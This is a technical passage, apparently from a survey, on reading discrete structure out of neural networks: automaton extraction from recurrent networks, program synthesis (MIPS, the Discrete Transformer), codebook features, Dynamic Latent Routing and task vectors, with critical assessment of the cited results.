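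There is a theoretical reason to expect such clusters. Mike Casey proved in 1996 that an RNN which robustly learns a regular language must organise its hidden states to correspond with the automaton. Answering every test string correctly does not establish robustness, because the network can still fail on longer strings. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) cites this proof and traces the extraction method to work by C. Lee Giles and colleagues in 1991 and 1992.

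### Extracting a parity checker

Most extraction methods collect hidden states, cluster them, read off the transitions and then merge equivalent states. Suppose an RNN with two hidden numbers has learned parity, and a researcher records its hidden state after each short string:

| String read | Hidden state | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0.3, 0.1) | even |
| 0 | (0.1, 0.9) | even |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | odd |
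| 00 | (0.2, 0.9) | even |
| 01 | (0.9, 0.2) | odd |
| 10 | (0.8, 0.1) | odd |
| 11 | (0.1, 0.8) | even |

K-means with K = 3 puts the start state alone in cluster A, the strings 0, 00 and 11 in cluster B, and the strings 1, 01 and 10 in cluster C. To find where B goes on reading a 1, the researcher takes the strings in B, adds a 1 to each and checks which cluster the new hidden state falls in. The string 0 becomes 01, which is in C. If the three-symbol strings also fall in B or C according to their parity, the full table is:

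| Cluster | Output | Next on 0 | Next on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | even | B | C |
| B | even | B | C |
| C | odd | C | B |

A and B have the same output and the same transitions, so any continuation produces the same outputs from either state. Hopcroft's algorithm merges all such pairs and returns the two-state parity checker.

With K = 2 on the same data, k-means groups the start state with the odd strings because it is nearer to them, and this creates a conflict. On reading a 0, the start state moves to the even cluster, while the other three strings in its cluster stay in the odd one. A common remedy is to keep the most frequent transition. Three of the cluster's four members agree on the transition for each symbol, and the same three are odd, so the cluster is labelled "odd". The resulting automaton has two states and the right transitions between them, but it gives the wrong answer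 on every string because it starts in "odd".

Ginn and colleagues split such clusters instead. When two conflicting transitions both occur more often than a chosen threshold, they train a simple classifier to separate the hidden states that take one transition from those that take the other, and each group becomes a new state. In the example, this would isolate the start state again if the threshold is low enough for a single occurrence to count.

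### Too many clusters, too few, and drift

The earliest methods divided each coordinate of the hidden state into equal intervals and treated every resulting cell as a possible state. Even two intervals per coordinate give about 10^30 cells when there are 100 coordinates. K-means avoids this exponential growth but requires the user to choose K. Marzouk gives the usual advice, which is to choose a generous K and let the merging step remove the surplus clusters. Merging can't separate strings that a cluster has wrongly combined.

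How large K must be depends heavily on the particular network, even among networks trained on the same task. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, trained networks with three layers of 10 hidden units to detect three consecutive zeros, a task that requires only four states. They increased K until the extracted automaton reached 70% accuracy. For a simple RNN, five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights needed 28, 28, 41, 84 and 180 clusters. For the GRU, a type of RNN with learned gates that control what it remembers, 200 clusters were not enough in three of the five runs. This was partly because the networks had not learned the task perfectly, so Casey's theorem does not apply to them. But even on an easier task, picking out 0110 from the 16 four-bit strings, the simple RNN needed between 5 and 22 clusters, depending on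 the run, to yield a perfect automaton.

Clusters that look clean on short strings may also blur on long ones. Marzouk analyses this through the largest factor L by which one step can stretch the distance between two hidden states g and h:

‖f(g, x) − f(h, x)‖ ≤ L‖g − h‖

If L is 1.1, a difference of 0.01 within a cluster could grow to 1.17 after 50 symbols, which exceeds the distance between the even and odd clusters in the example. If L is 0.9, differences within a cluster shrink, but the distance between the clusters also shrinks, from about 1 to 0.005, making even and odd hard to distinguish. A reliable parity network has to pull hidden states together within each cluster while keeping the clusters apart. Ginn and colleagues add a training penalty that discourages the weight matrices from stretching vectors, and report that this made extraction more robust.

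Agreement on test strings also doesn't prove that an automaton is equivalent to the network. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that no algorithm can decide in general whether an RNN language model and a probabilistic automaton give every string the same weight. Their result applies to networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and assumes exact arithmetic. With limited-precision numbers, the question is decidable in principle, but there are far too many states to check one by one.

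### The Tomita languages

The standard benchmark for extraction is a set of seven regular languages that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), Merrill and Tsilivis trained RNNs with 100 hidden units on each language until the networks made no errors on held-out strings, then extracted automata without fixing the number of states in advance.

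Their method begins with a tree that has one state for each distinct prefix of 300 sample strings. Each state stores the network's hidden state after that prefix and its prediction of whether the prefix belongs to the language. The algorithm merges two states if their predictions agree and the cosine similarity of their hidden states exceeds 1 − κ, with κ normally 0.01. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.) Merging creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings beyond the sampled ones that the tree covered. In Tomita 2, where the valid strings repeat "ab", merging the state for "ab" with the start state lets the automaton handle "abab", "ababab" and so on.

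The table compares this method with k-means at K = 20. The state counts leave out the error state, from which a string can no longer become valid.

| Language | Valid strings | States needed | Accuracy, state merging | Accuracy, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only a's | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | "ab" repeated | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | an even number of b's after any odd number of a's | 4 | 100% | 100% |
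| 4 | no "aaa" | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | even numbers of both a's and b's | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | numbers of a's and b's with the same remainder on division by 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | b's, then a's, then b's, then a's | 4 | 99.6% | 57.4% |

On Tomita 7, state merging recovered the exact automaton in three of five runs, while k-means produced a single-state automaton that did little better than guessing. The merging threshold κ still has to be set by hand, but setting it too low does little harm. On Tomita 2, κ = 0.01 left redundant states, which the final minimisation removed, whereas κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string.

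All the networks reached perfect accuracy within one or two passes through the training data, and Merrill and Tsilivis kept training them for about 20 more. As training continued, the number of states left after merging tended to fall for Tomita languages 1 to 6, with occasional increases. Extracting a correct automaton for Tomita 6 required far fewer sample strings after the twentieth pass than after the second. Accuracy was perfect at both points, so it did not reveal this change in internal organisation. One possible cause is that weights grow during training and push each hidden unit toward −1 or 1, the limits of its range, which leaves less room for variation within a state.

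van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed the same process on parity by extracting an automaton after every pass through the training data. Their RNN had 100 hidden units and saw all strings of up to 10 symbols. The automaton first grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each string, which amounts to memorising the answers. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged for the automaton to become finite, the error fell for strings of every length at once, up to the longest they tested, 10,000 symbols.

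Why would training merge states when memorisation already gives the right answers? If two strings have nearby hidden states and need the same outputs, moving one toward the other often reduces the error, because nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. From a simplified model of this effect, van Rossem and Saxe derive an approximate condition for two strings to merge. They must require the same answer after every continuation in the training data, and

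C < N · G^(n−m)

Here C is a constant that depends on the network, N is the number of continuations, G is the scale of the initial weights, m is the length of the shorter string, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. Because G is less than 1, the right-hand side grows with m, so long strings merge more easily than short ones. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment agreed on every continuation.

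Many pairs that could have merged did not, and the final automaton had far more than two states until Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it. So the clustering hypothesis is too strong if it means one cluster per state. Several clusters can perform the same computation, and a researcher who compared only their positions would count them as different computations. The clusters also depend on the training setup. With too little data or large initial weights, the network fitted all its training strings but performed at chance on strings of 100 symbols.

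### From clusters to Python

An automaton with numbered states shows which state follows which, but not what the states mean. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) goes further with MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which turns a trained RNN into a short Python program. MIPS searches for the smallest RNN that solves a task perfectly and rewrites its weights in a simpler, equivalent form. It then looks for bits or integers in the hidden states and searches for formulas that connect them.

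If the hidden states form 2^b clusters, the Boolean autoencoder gives each cluster a different string of b bits. It tries every possible assignment and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

The integer autoencoder looks for a lattice, a regularly spaced grid that may be stretched or slanted. It writes each hidden state as

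h = Ak + b

where k is a list of integers, A contains the grid's directions and spacings, and b is an offset. In one dimension, suppose the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps between them are multiples of 1.5, so A = 1.5 and b = 0.2, and the states stand for the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The lattice also assigns the integer 3 to the value 4.7, which never occurred in the data. Ordinary clustering has no way to do this, because it can only name groups it has seen.

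Binary addition shows the whole process. The RNN receives one digit from each of two numbers at a time, starting with the smallest place, and outputs one digit of the sum. Its hidden states form four tight clusters, which MIPS encodes as an output bit a and a carry bit b. With c and d as the incoming digits, the program it found is:

a_next = b XOR c XOR d

b_next = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

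XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, the network reads the digit pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The first two pairs each give output 0 and carry 1, and the third gives output 1 and carry 0. The output is 001 with the smallest place first, which is 4. This is the addition method taught at school. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a program checker, to prove that the code correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

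An exact program can still be hard to read. For a task that adds the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without its simplification step produced correct code full of constants such as 198 and 483. With simplification, the code stored the last five numbers and added them up. The two programs describe the same network in different coordinates.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark, and GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is now only of historical interest, and it was uneven even then, because GPT-4 Turbo was given a single pair of ten-number lists per task and three attempts. The choice of tasks also favoured MIPS, because Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that their RNNs could not learn perfectly. MIPS still failed to translate about half of the remaining networks into programs.

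The failures had two main causes. In some networks, noise or non-linear distortion gave a few hidden states the wrong integer, and a single wrong entry makes the search for an exact formula fail. This happened on a task that subtracts the absolute value of one number from that of the next. Other networks kept their information in continuous quantities rather than discrete states, and no set of clusters can represent those quantities exactly. This happened on tasks that require finding the digit that has occurred most often so far. MIPS also failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7, though it succeeded in base 2.

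*Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a Discrete Transformer, which is discrete by design and so needs no separate autoencoder. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends automaton extraction to very large or infinite alphabets. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) writes programs that predict where a language model's attention heads attend. These programs could replace up to 30–40% of the heads without reducing the model's question-answering ability. However, they describe only where a head attends, and most heads still have no adequate program.

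Ginn and colleagues returned to RNNs, but with real words instead of artificial languages. They extracted transducers, which are automata that write an output as they read. Their transducer for adding grammatical endings to Cebuano words matched the accuracy of one built by hand, 86.5% on unseen examples, but used 280 states instead of 30. In Tagalog, the extracted transducer reached 38% and the handmade one 78%. Turning spelling into pronunciation was harder, with accuracies from 6% in Korean to 60% in Romanian. One reason is that the RNN reads from left to right, so it must output a sound for the "c" in "cat" or "cent" before reading the next letter.

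### What makes small recurrent networks favourable

Each network in the parity and Tomita experiments learned a single task, so its clusters could not reflect a mixture of tasks. The researchers knew the correct automaton in advance and could check an extracted one exactly. The correct automaton never needed more than a handful of states. A language model, in contrast, performs many tasks with the same weights, and reference automata are available only for the simplest of them.

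The architecture of an RNN also helps, because its hidden state contains all the information it keeps about earlier inputs. Two strings that produce the same hidden state will lead to the same outputs for any further input, so a cluster can stand for a complete state of the computation. A transformer has no such vector at a single position, because its attention heads can draw on every earlier position. When van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction, in which results wrap around like the hours on a clock, they found merging in its attention patterns but no clear merging in its hidden activations.

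## Networks trained with discrete codes inside them

A transformer's activations may never form clean clusters, so some researchers build a discrete step into the network and train it with that step in place. The codes they read are then ones the network uses. But this training changes the network, so a finding about the new network may not hold for the original.

### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, start with a trained transformer and insert codebooks after its attention heads, its MLP blocks or both. Each codebook compares the activation a with every code vector c_i by cosine similarity:

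sim(a, c_i) = (a · c_i) / (‖a‖ ‖c_i‖)

It then replaces a with the sum of the k most similar vectors. With the same four vectors as before, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the activation (0.9, 0.3) has cosine similarities of 0.95, 0.32, −0.95 and −0.32, so it becomes (1, 0) if k is 1 and (1, 1) if k is 2. The activation (9, 3) gives the same results, because cosine similarity does not depend on length.

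Each code is either included in the sum or not, so its strength carries no information. One code from a codebook of 10,000 carries at most 14 bits, and eight codes carry at most 91. A vector of 1,024 numbers carries 4,096 bits even at four bits per number.

The whole network then goes through further training with this loss:

L = L_LM + λ · MSE(C(a), sg[a])

L_LM is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, C(a) is the codebook's output, and MSE is the mean squared error. The second term, with λ set to 1, keeps the code vectors close to the activations they replace. As in a VQ-VAE, the straight-through estimator carries gradients past the choice of codes, but these codes must also let the rest of the language model predict text.

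### An automaton with 100 states

To check the codes against a known answer, Tamkin and colleagues built a dataset called TokFSM from an automaton with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten equally likely successors, which they picked at random when they built the automaton. Each training example is a walk of up to 64 transitions, written as a string of digits, so the walk 18, 00, 39 becomes 180039. The model reads one digit at a time, so it has to learn which pairs of digits form a state as well as which transitions the automaton allows.

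The trained transformers had four layers, four attention heads per layer and activations of 128 numbers. The table gives the accuracy of several versions, whose codebooks had between 2,000 and 20,000 codes. A random guess at the next state would be a valid transition 10% of the time.

| Codebooks on | Active codes (k) | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
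| attention | 1 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| attention and MLP | 1 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| attention and MLP | 4 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| attention and MLP | 16 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| attention and MLP | 128 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

Next-digit accuracy hardly varies because the successors are random, and even a perfect model would get fewer than half of the digits right. The share of valid transitions is more informative.

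Tamkin and colleagues analyzed in detail the model with k = 1 on both attention and MLP blocks. In its last three MLP layers, they found "state codes", which are active on the second digit of one state. For example, code 2543 in MLP layer 2 is active on the 0 of state 40. They also found "state-plus-digit codes", which are active on one digit when it follows one state. A layer has only 128 neurons, too few for each of the 100 states and 686 state-plus-digit combinations to have its own.

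On average, 97.1% of the tokens that activated a state code belonged to that code's state. For each code, the single neuron that best detected the same state was also tested, with its cut-off set so that it detected the state as often as the code did. The average for these neurons was 70.5%. Superposition makes single neurons poor detectors anyway, so a comparison with sparse autoencoder features would have been a harder test.

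The codes also affect the model's predictions. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active state codes in the MLP layers with the codes for a different state, then compared the model's predictions with those for the new state. Across 500 random cases, the predictions moved most of the way to the new state's. With state-plus-digit codes, the two sets of predictions became almost identical. Changing the codes in only one MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. The information is evidently present in several MLP layers at once, so changing one layer at a time would have underestimated the codes' effect.

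These results are clean, but the model had lost much of its ability. It made valid transitions 63.65% of the time, compared with 96.77% for the model without codebooks. If errors were independent, the model with codebooks would make ten valid transitions in a row about 1% of the time, and the model without them about 72% of the time. The versions that nearly matched the original either had no codebooks on their MLP blocks, where the state codes appeared, or had 128 codes active at once in every codebook, which would be far harder to interpret.

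Some of the invalid transitions may come from codes that cover more than one state. Nearly all the codes in the first MLP layer were pure, but purity fell in later layers, where states with similar predictions tended to share a code. A recurrent network can merge two equivalent states without losing information, but two TokFSM states almost never have the same ten successors, so a shared code loses a distinction that the task requires, unless another layer preserves it.

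The model left most of its codebook unused, as often happens in VQ-VAEs. Of the 10,000 codes in each MLP layer, it used 11 in the first layer and between 247 and 1,027 in the others. But smaller codebooks gave lower accuracy, so the extra codes seem to help during training.

### Codebooks in language models

The same method works on ordinary text, but it makes the model less accurate and slower. Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters and trained it on Wikipedia articles. With eight active codes per attention head, next-token accuracy was 46.68%, compared with 50.52% without codebooks. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters reached 46.75% on the same articles, so the codebooks lowered accuracy about as much as shrinking the model by more than half. Codebooks on the MLP blocks gave a lower accuracy, 42.47% with 100 active codes. Splitting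 each MLP activation into 16 pieces, with a separate codebook for each piece, raised this to 48.46%. The codebooks also cut the speed of text generation by at least half.

Most codes had a recognisable meaning in a much smaller model, with one layer and 21 million parameters, but many in the larger model did not. The larger model's recognisable codes included some for months, for names beginning with B and for whole topics such as football. When Tamkin and colleagues activated football codes in eight of its attention codebooks at every token, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%.

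### Dynamic Latent Routing

Codebook features replace an activation with codes. Yu, Su and Abdullah (2026), in *Dynamic Latent Routing*, leave the activation in place and add a code's vector to it. They divide the text into chunks, usually of four tokens. At one chosen layer, a matrix W called the routing head reads the residual stream h at the first token of chunk m and gives every code a score:

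z_m = W sg[h_first(m)]

The model picks a code a_m from these scores and adds that code's vector e, multiplied by a fixed number α, to the residual stream at every token t in the chunk:

h_t ← h_t + α e_(a_m)

A vector used in this way is called a steering vector because it shifts what the model does next. There are usually 32 of them. The original residual stream also continues, so the codes record only some of the information that later layers receive.

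Nobody labels the right codes in advance, so training has to search for them. For each training text x, the routing head samples several sequences of codes, and the model calculates how probable the text is under each. The best sequence, a, then serves to update the routing head, the steering vectors and the language model together, with this loss:

L = −log p(x) − log [p(x|a) / sg(p(x))] − α_p log p(a|x) + α_r KL(p(a) ‖ p_Zipf)

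The first term trains the model to predict the text without any codes. The second trains it to predict the text with the chosen codes. The second term's denominator is treated as a constant, so the denominator doesn't affect the gradient. The third term trains the routing head to pick the winning sequence by itself. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The fourth term uses it to push pairs of consecutive codes toward a distribution in which a few pairs are common, most are rare and no code follows itself. When Yu and colleagues removed this term, nearly every chunk received the same code. When they removed the search by sampling only one sequence per text, accuracy fell by five percentage points on average. Sampling eight sequences worked no better than sampling four.

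They tested the method on six language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. It beat ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the same questions without codes) by 6.6 points on average, so these codes did not lower accuracy the way codebook features did. However, the size of the gain depends on which layer is steered, and the main results use the best layer for each model. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 55.3% on ScienceQA's school-science questions when steered at layer 1. When steered at nine other layers, it scored between 47.2% and 50.2%, close to the 48.0% it reached with ordinary fine-tuning.

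To see how much the trained models rely on their codes, Yu and colleagues set the steering vectors to zero:

| Model | ScienceQA with codes | Codes removed | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55.3% | 49.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.1% | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.3% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6% | 63.2% | 61.8% |

In all four models, removing the codes eliminates most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning and has little other effect. This is consistent with the loss function, whose first term preserves the model's ability to work without codes.

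Ablating a single code matters much less. Yu and colleagues ablated four codes in each of these models, one at a time, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.71 to 2.74 points, depending on the model. The effect varied by topic, and accuracy sometimes rose. In Qwen3-0.6B, ablating code 0 lowered accuracy on physics by 4.0 points and raised it on biology by 3.6. In Qwen3-4B, ablating code 0 raised accuracy on chemistry by 9.8 points. For example, the model had answered that a can of soda fizzing over is a chemical change, but with the code ablated it correctly answered that the change is physical. The smaller of these shifts could be due to chance, because the margin of error is about two points on all 2,224 questions and wider for a single topic.

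### Codes for the steps of arithmetic

School science has no agreed list of intermediate steps to compare the codes with, but column arithmetic does. Philip Quirke, Clement Neo and Fazl Barez had drawn up a list in 2024, in a study of how transformers add and subtract. Yu and colleagues use ten of these subtasks, five for each operation:

| Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|
| the two digits add up to 8 or less, so there is no carry | the upper digit is large enough, so there is no borrow |
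| the digits add up to 10 or more and create a carry | the upper digit is smaller and creates a borrow |
| the digits add up to 9, so a carry depends on the columns to the right | the digits are equal, so a borrow depends on the columns to the right |
| the column receives a carry | the column receives a borrow |
| a carry passes through a run of columns that add up to 9 | a borrow passes through a run of columns with equal digits |

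A transformer with two layers, one head per layer and about 100,000 parameters was trained on 100,000 six-digit addition problems. It had 30 codes and assigned one to each digit of the answer. In 959,271 + 040,756 = 1,000,027, the tens column creates a carry that passes through the next four columns. The model assigned code 3 to the units, code 16 to the tens, and mostly codes 2 and 6 to those four columns.

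On 2,600 test problems, the model used 23 of the 30 codes. For most of these codes, at least 70% of uses were on a single subtask, although training included no subtask labels. For example, 93% of code 21's uses were on long runs of carries, and 88% of code 23's uses were on long runs of borrows.

Yu and colleagues then disrupted the codes by shuffling them within each problem, replacing each one with a random code, or replacing them all with the same "unknown" marker.

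| Codes | All problems | Additions without carries | Six-column carries | Four-column borrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as the model chose them | 95.5% | 100% | 97% | 85% |
| shuffled | 26.6% | 24% | 27% | 6% |
| random | 12.3% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| knocked out | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Their figures show that random replacement does more harm than shuffling on long carries, although they conclude the reverse at one point in their commentary.

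### Subtask or position?

The fall from 95.5% to 0.1% shows that this network depends on having the codes, but not that they carry out the arithmetic. Training had put a code at every answer digit, and a network trained that way is likely to fail without its codes whatever they represent. A network of the same size without codes solved 73% of the problems, so most of the arithmetic can be done without them. The marker itself may also have caused some of the drop. On ScienceQA, setting the steering vectors to zero simply removed them, and the models kept working. The arithmetic model may also differ in design, because Yu and colleagues describe its codes as inserted into the sequence of digits rather than added to the residual stream.

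Shuffling avoids the unfamiliar marker but, like random replacement, it puts codes in places where they rarely occur, because each code appears mainly at one or two digit positions. Accuracy would therefore fall even if a code indicated only a position, such as "third digit of the answer".

Position could also account for some of the match between codes and subtasks. The test problems come in 26 groups, several of which consist entirely of long runs of carries or borrows, and within such a group the position of a digit largely determines its subtask. If a carry passed through the fourth column in 80% of the test additions, a code that meant only "fourth column of an addition" would coincide with passing on a carry 80% of the time. Yu and colleagues do not report how well position and operation alone would predict the subtask. When they gave a language model examples of code 0, it described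 the code as marking the tens position whatever the carry. The specialised codes they list also come in pairs. At one position, code 21 is used for additions and code 23 for subtractions, and at another, code 6 is used mostly for additions and code 7 for subtractions.

There is some evidence that the codes do more than repeat the position and the operation, which the network can already read from the problem. The network with codes solved 22 percentage points more of the problems than the network without them, and 33 points more on six-column carries. Codes that only repeated known information would probably not have helped so much. But the additional vectors might help for reasons unrelated to subtasks. A more decisive experiment would swap codes between two additions at the same position, one with a carry passing through and one without, and check whether the answer digit changes by one.

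Yu and colleagues tried to repair wrong answers by replacing the code at one position with each of the 29 others in turn. At three of the five positions, at least one replacement worked for 27–31% of the errors. Some of these successes could be luck, because each error got 29 attempts and there are only ten possible digits. The best single replacement, code 25 for code 16 at one position, corrected ten answers and made five correct answers wrong.

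The 70% figure also gives every code equal weight, regardless of how often the model used it. The most common code, code 1, appeared 6,359 times, at least a third of all assignments, and no subtask accounted for more than 24% of its uses. The purity figures for some other codes conflict. Code 20 appears once as a code used for runs of borrows 84% of the time, and once as an unspecialised code whose most common subtask, receiving a borrow, makes up 24% of its uses.

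### The Discrete Transformer

Training gives the Discrete Transformer of *Weights to Code* discrete wiring, meaning a discrete choice of which numbers each component uses. Its activations remain ordinary numbers, and it has no codebook. The discrete wiring allows the trained network to be translated into a Python program.

The residual stream is a list of separate variables. Each component appends its output to the list as a new variable instead of adding it to what is already there, so outputs can't overlap and superposition can't arise. A component picks its inputs u from the list h like this:

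u = S(W, τ) h

W contains a learned score for each variable, and S turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how evenly S spreads the weights. Training lowers τ from 10, where a component reads a mixture of many variables, to 0.1, where nearly all the weight is on one. For example, three variables might begin with weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 and end with weights close to 1, 0 and 0. Attention heads use the same function to copy a single number from a single position. The MLP blocks consist of small networks that normally read two variables and output one.

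The extraction procedure handles each type of component separately. A statistical test checks whether each attention head always copies from the same distance back, or always copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window. A symbolic regression program searches for a short formula that fits each small MLP's recorded inputs and outputs. The procedure then works back from the output, dropping variables with negligible weights and replacing each remaining variable with its formula until only the original inputs are left.

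One task is to report whether the last two bits, x_t and x_(t−1), differ. The trained network copies the previous bit with its attention heads and combines the two bits in a small MLP, whose formula is:

v = 3.57 (x_(t−1) − 0.41)(x_t − 0.41) − 0.61

The output is −0.56v + 0.17x_t + 0.17x_(t−1). Multiplied out and rounded, this is:

y = x_t + x_(t−1) − 2 x_t x_(t−1)

The result is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ, so the odd-looking constants implement an exact rule.

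*Weights to Code* trains a separate network of one or two layers for each of 29 tasks. Of these, 24 have whole-number answers, and the extracted program was perfect on 20 of them. MIPS, the method for extracting programs from recurrent networks, was perfect on 21 of the same 24. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as moving averages and falling objects, to which MIPS doesn't apply. Most of the tasks come from the MIPS benchmark, but *Weights to Code* leaves out those whose rules the symbolic regression program cannot express, such as recognising palindromes, so the success rate is weak evidence of how the method would do on an arbitrary task.

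The four failures were binary addition (99% accuracy), balanced parentheses (98%), binary division by three (67%) and the motion of a particle in a magnetic field (2%). Each program's error is about the same as the network's training error, so the extraction was accurate but the network had not fully learned the task. The restricted wiring is a likely reason. Each head copies one number and each small MLP reads two, so combining information from longer sequences can require more layers.

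A program can also get every test answer right and still depend on the conditions of training. All the sequences had a length of ten. For a running total, the network reads ten inputs followed by the totals so far. Each new total is the latest total plus the next input, which is always nine places back, so the extracted program contains the number 9. With 20 inputs the program would give wrong answers, because the distance would be 19. The MIPS program for binary addition has no such limit.

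The architecture also affects which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two consecutive numbers, a network with small MLPs starts from the previous number and adds the difference if the current one is larger. When the researchers removed the small MLPs, an attention head learned to copy the larger number directly. On a task that simulates a spring, the network usually learned the rule:

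y_t = y_(t−1) − y_(t−2) + x_t

When they hid the two most recent outputs from it, it learned another rule that gives the same results:

y_t = −y_(t−3) + x_t + x_(t−1)

Several mechanisms can solve the same task correctly, and a program extracted from a specially designed network shows only the one that the network's design favoured. An ordinary transformer might use a different one.

### Studying a different network

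Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with codebook features, where the network under study is a new one. In a separate test of which parts of their training method mattered, they froze the original weights and trained only the codebooks, which they placed on the attention heads:

| What they trained | TokFSM, valid transitions | 410M model, next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| network and codebooks | 96.39% | 46.16% |
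| codebooks only, to predict text | 58.48% | 31.22% |
| codebooks only, to reconstruct activations | 43.44% | 28.35% |

These runs were not tuned thoroughly, so the true gaps may be smaller. Still, codes that only reconstruct the original activations appear to lose much of the information the original network depends on, and the codebook models perform well largely because the rest of the network adapted to the codes.

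Ustaomeroglu and colleagues keep the language model fixed and never feed their VQ-VAE codes back into it. The codes describe the original network, but may omit information that it uses. Codes built into a network are part of its computation, but that computation may have changed to suit them. The loss in Dynamic Latent Routing also rewards the use of varied codes, so finding different codes on different subtasks is weaker evidence that an ordinary network separates those subtasks too.

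This objection no longer applies if people use the network with codes in place of the original. The remaining concern is lost performance, which varies widely between the three designs. Dynamic Latent Routing improved accuracy but leaves most of the computation in continuous activations. Codebook features make more of the computation discrete, but a 410-million-parameter model that uses them predicts text only about as well as an ordinary 160-million-parameter model. The Discrete Transformer is the easiest of the three to interpret, though it has so far learned only small algorithmic tasks.

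## Whether activations group by task without labels

Researchers can also leave a network unmodified and check whether its activations already group by task. Many of these studies use in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For instance, a language model given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" continues with "slow". The prompt never names the task, so any grouping must come from the examples.

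### Task vectors

A task vector is an activation, or an average of several, that carries information about which task a prompt's examples demonstrate. Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson described the standard method in 2023. The researcher runs the model on a prompt of examples that ends in an arrow and copies the residual stream at that arrow from a middle layer. They then run the model on a prompt without examples, such as "big →", and overwrite the residual stream at its arrow with the copy. If the model answers "small", the vector was enough to specify the task. When Dong, Jiang and colleagues tried this on Llama-13B in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), average accuracy across five kinds of task rose from 10% to 72%.

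A single task vector can't represent some tasks. In Llama-7B, task vectors gave 91% accuracy on converting letters to upper case and 99% on converting them to lower case. But when the examples went in both directions, as in "a → A, B → b", accuracy fell to 55%, although the model scored 100% with the full prompt. The full prompt must therefore provide information that the vector at the last arrow lacks. Dong and colleagues conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. From one example, a simplified transformer can learn only a matrix W of rank one, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. If W turns x into y and y into x, then both are multiples of that vector, and the swap works only if y = x or y = −x.

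Researchers normally compute a task vector from prompts they already know belong to one task. This does not show whether the activations would group by task without those labels.

### Clusters in small transformers

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer from scratch on prompts of the form x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. Each f was a weighted sum of six numbers, with different weights in each prompt. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using task labels, to plot the activations at the answer tokens for three such functions. Clusters began to appear at the input to the third layer but still overlapped considerably. Inserting a task vector into a prompt without examples gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random prediction.

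Yang and colleagues found no sign of task encoding when they put a separator between x and f(x), like the arrow in a language prompt. In deeper networks, the task information seemed to spread across layers. The plot is also weak evidence for discrete groups. The training functions varied continuously, but the three in the plot were far apart (each returned a different one of the six numbers), and widely spaced points on a continuum can look like clusters.

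Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used discrete tasks. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from K Markov chains. The chains share the same ten states, but each has its own transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving from each state to the next. The network never receives a label for the chain.

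For some values of K, the network learns to recognise the chain and retrieve its table. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, the second attention layer averages these vectors into a task vector φ, and the second MLP block, ψ, combines φ with the current state:

φ_n = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_(i−1), s_i)

prediction = ψ(s_n, φ_n)

λ has to be non-linear. The sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB contain equal numbers of As and Bs, so if λ simply added one vector for each state in the pair, the two averages would be practically the same. A non-linear λ can give the pair AA its own vector, and AA occurs only in the second sequence.

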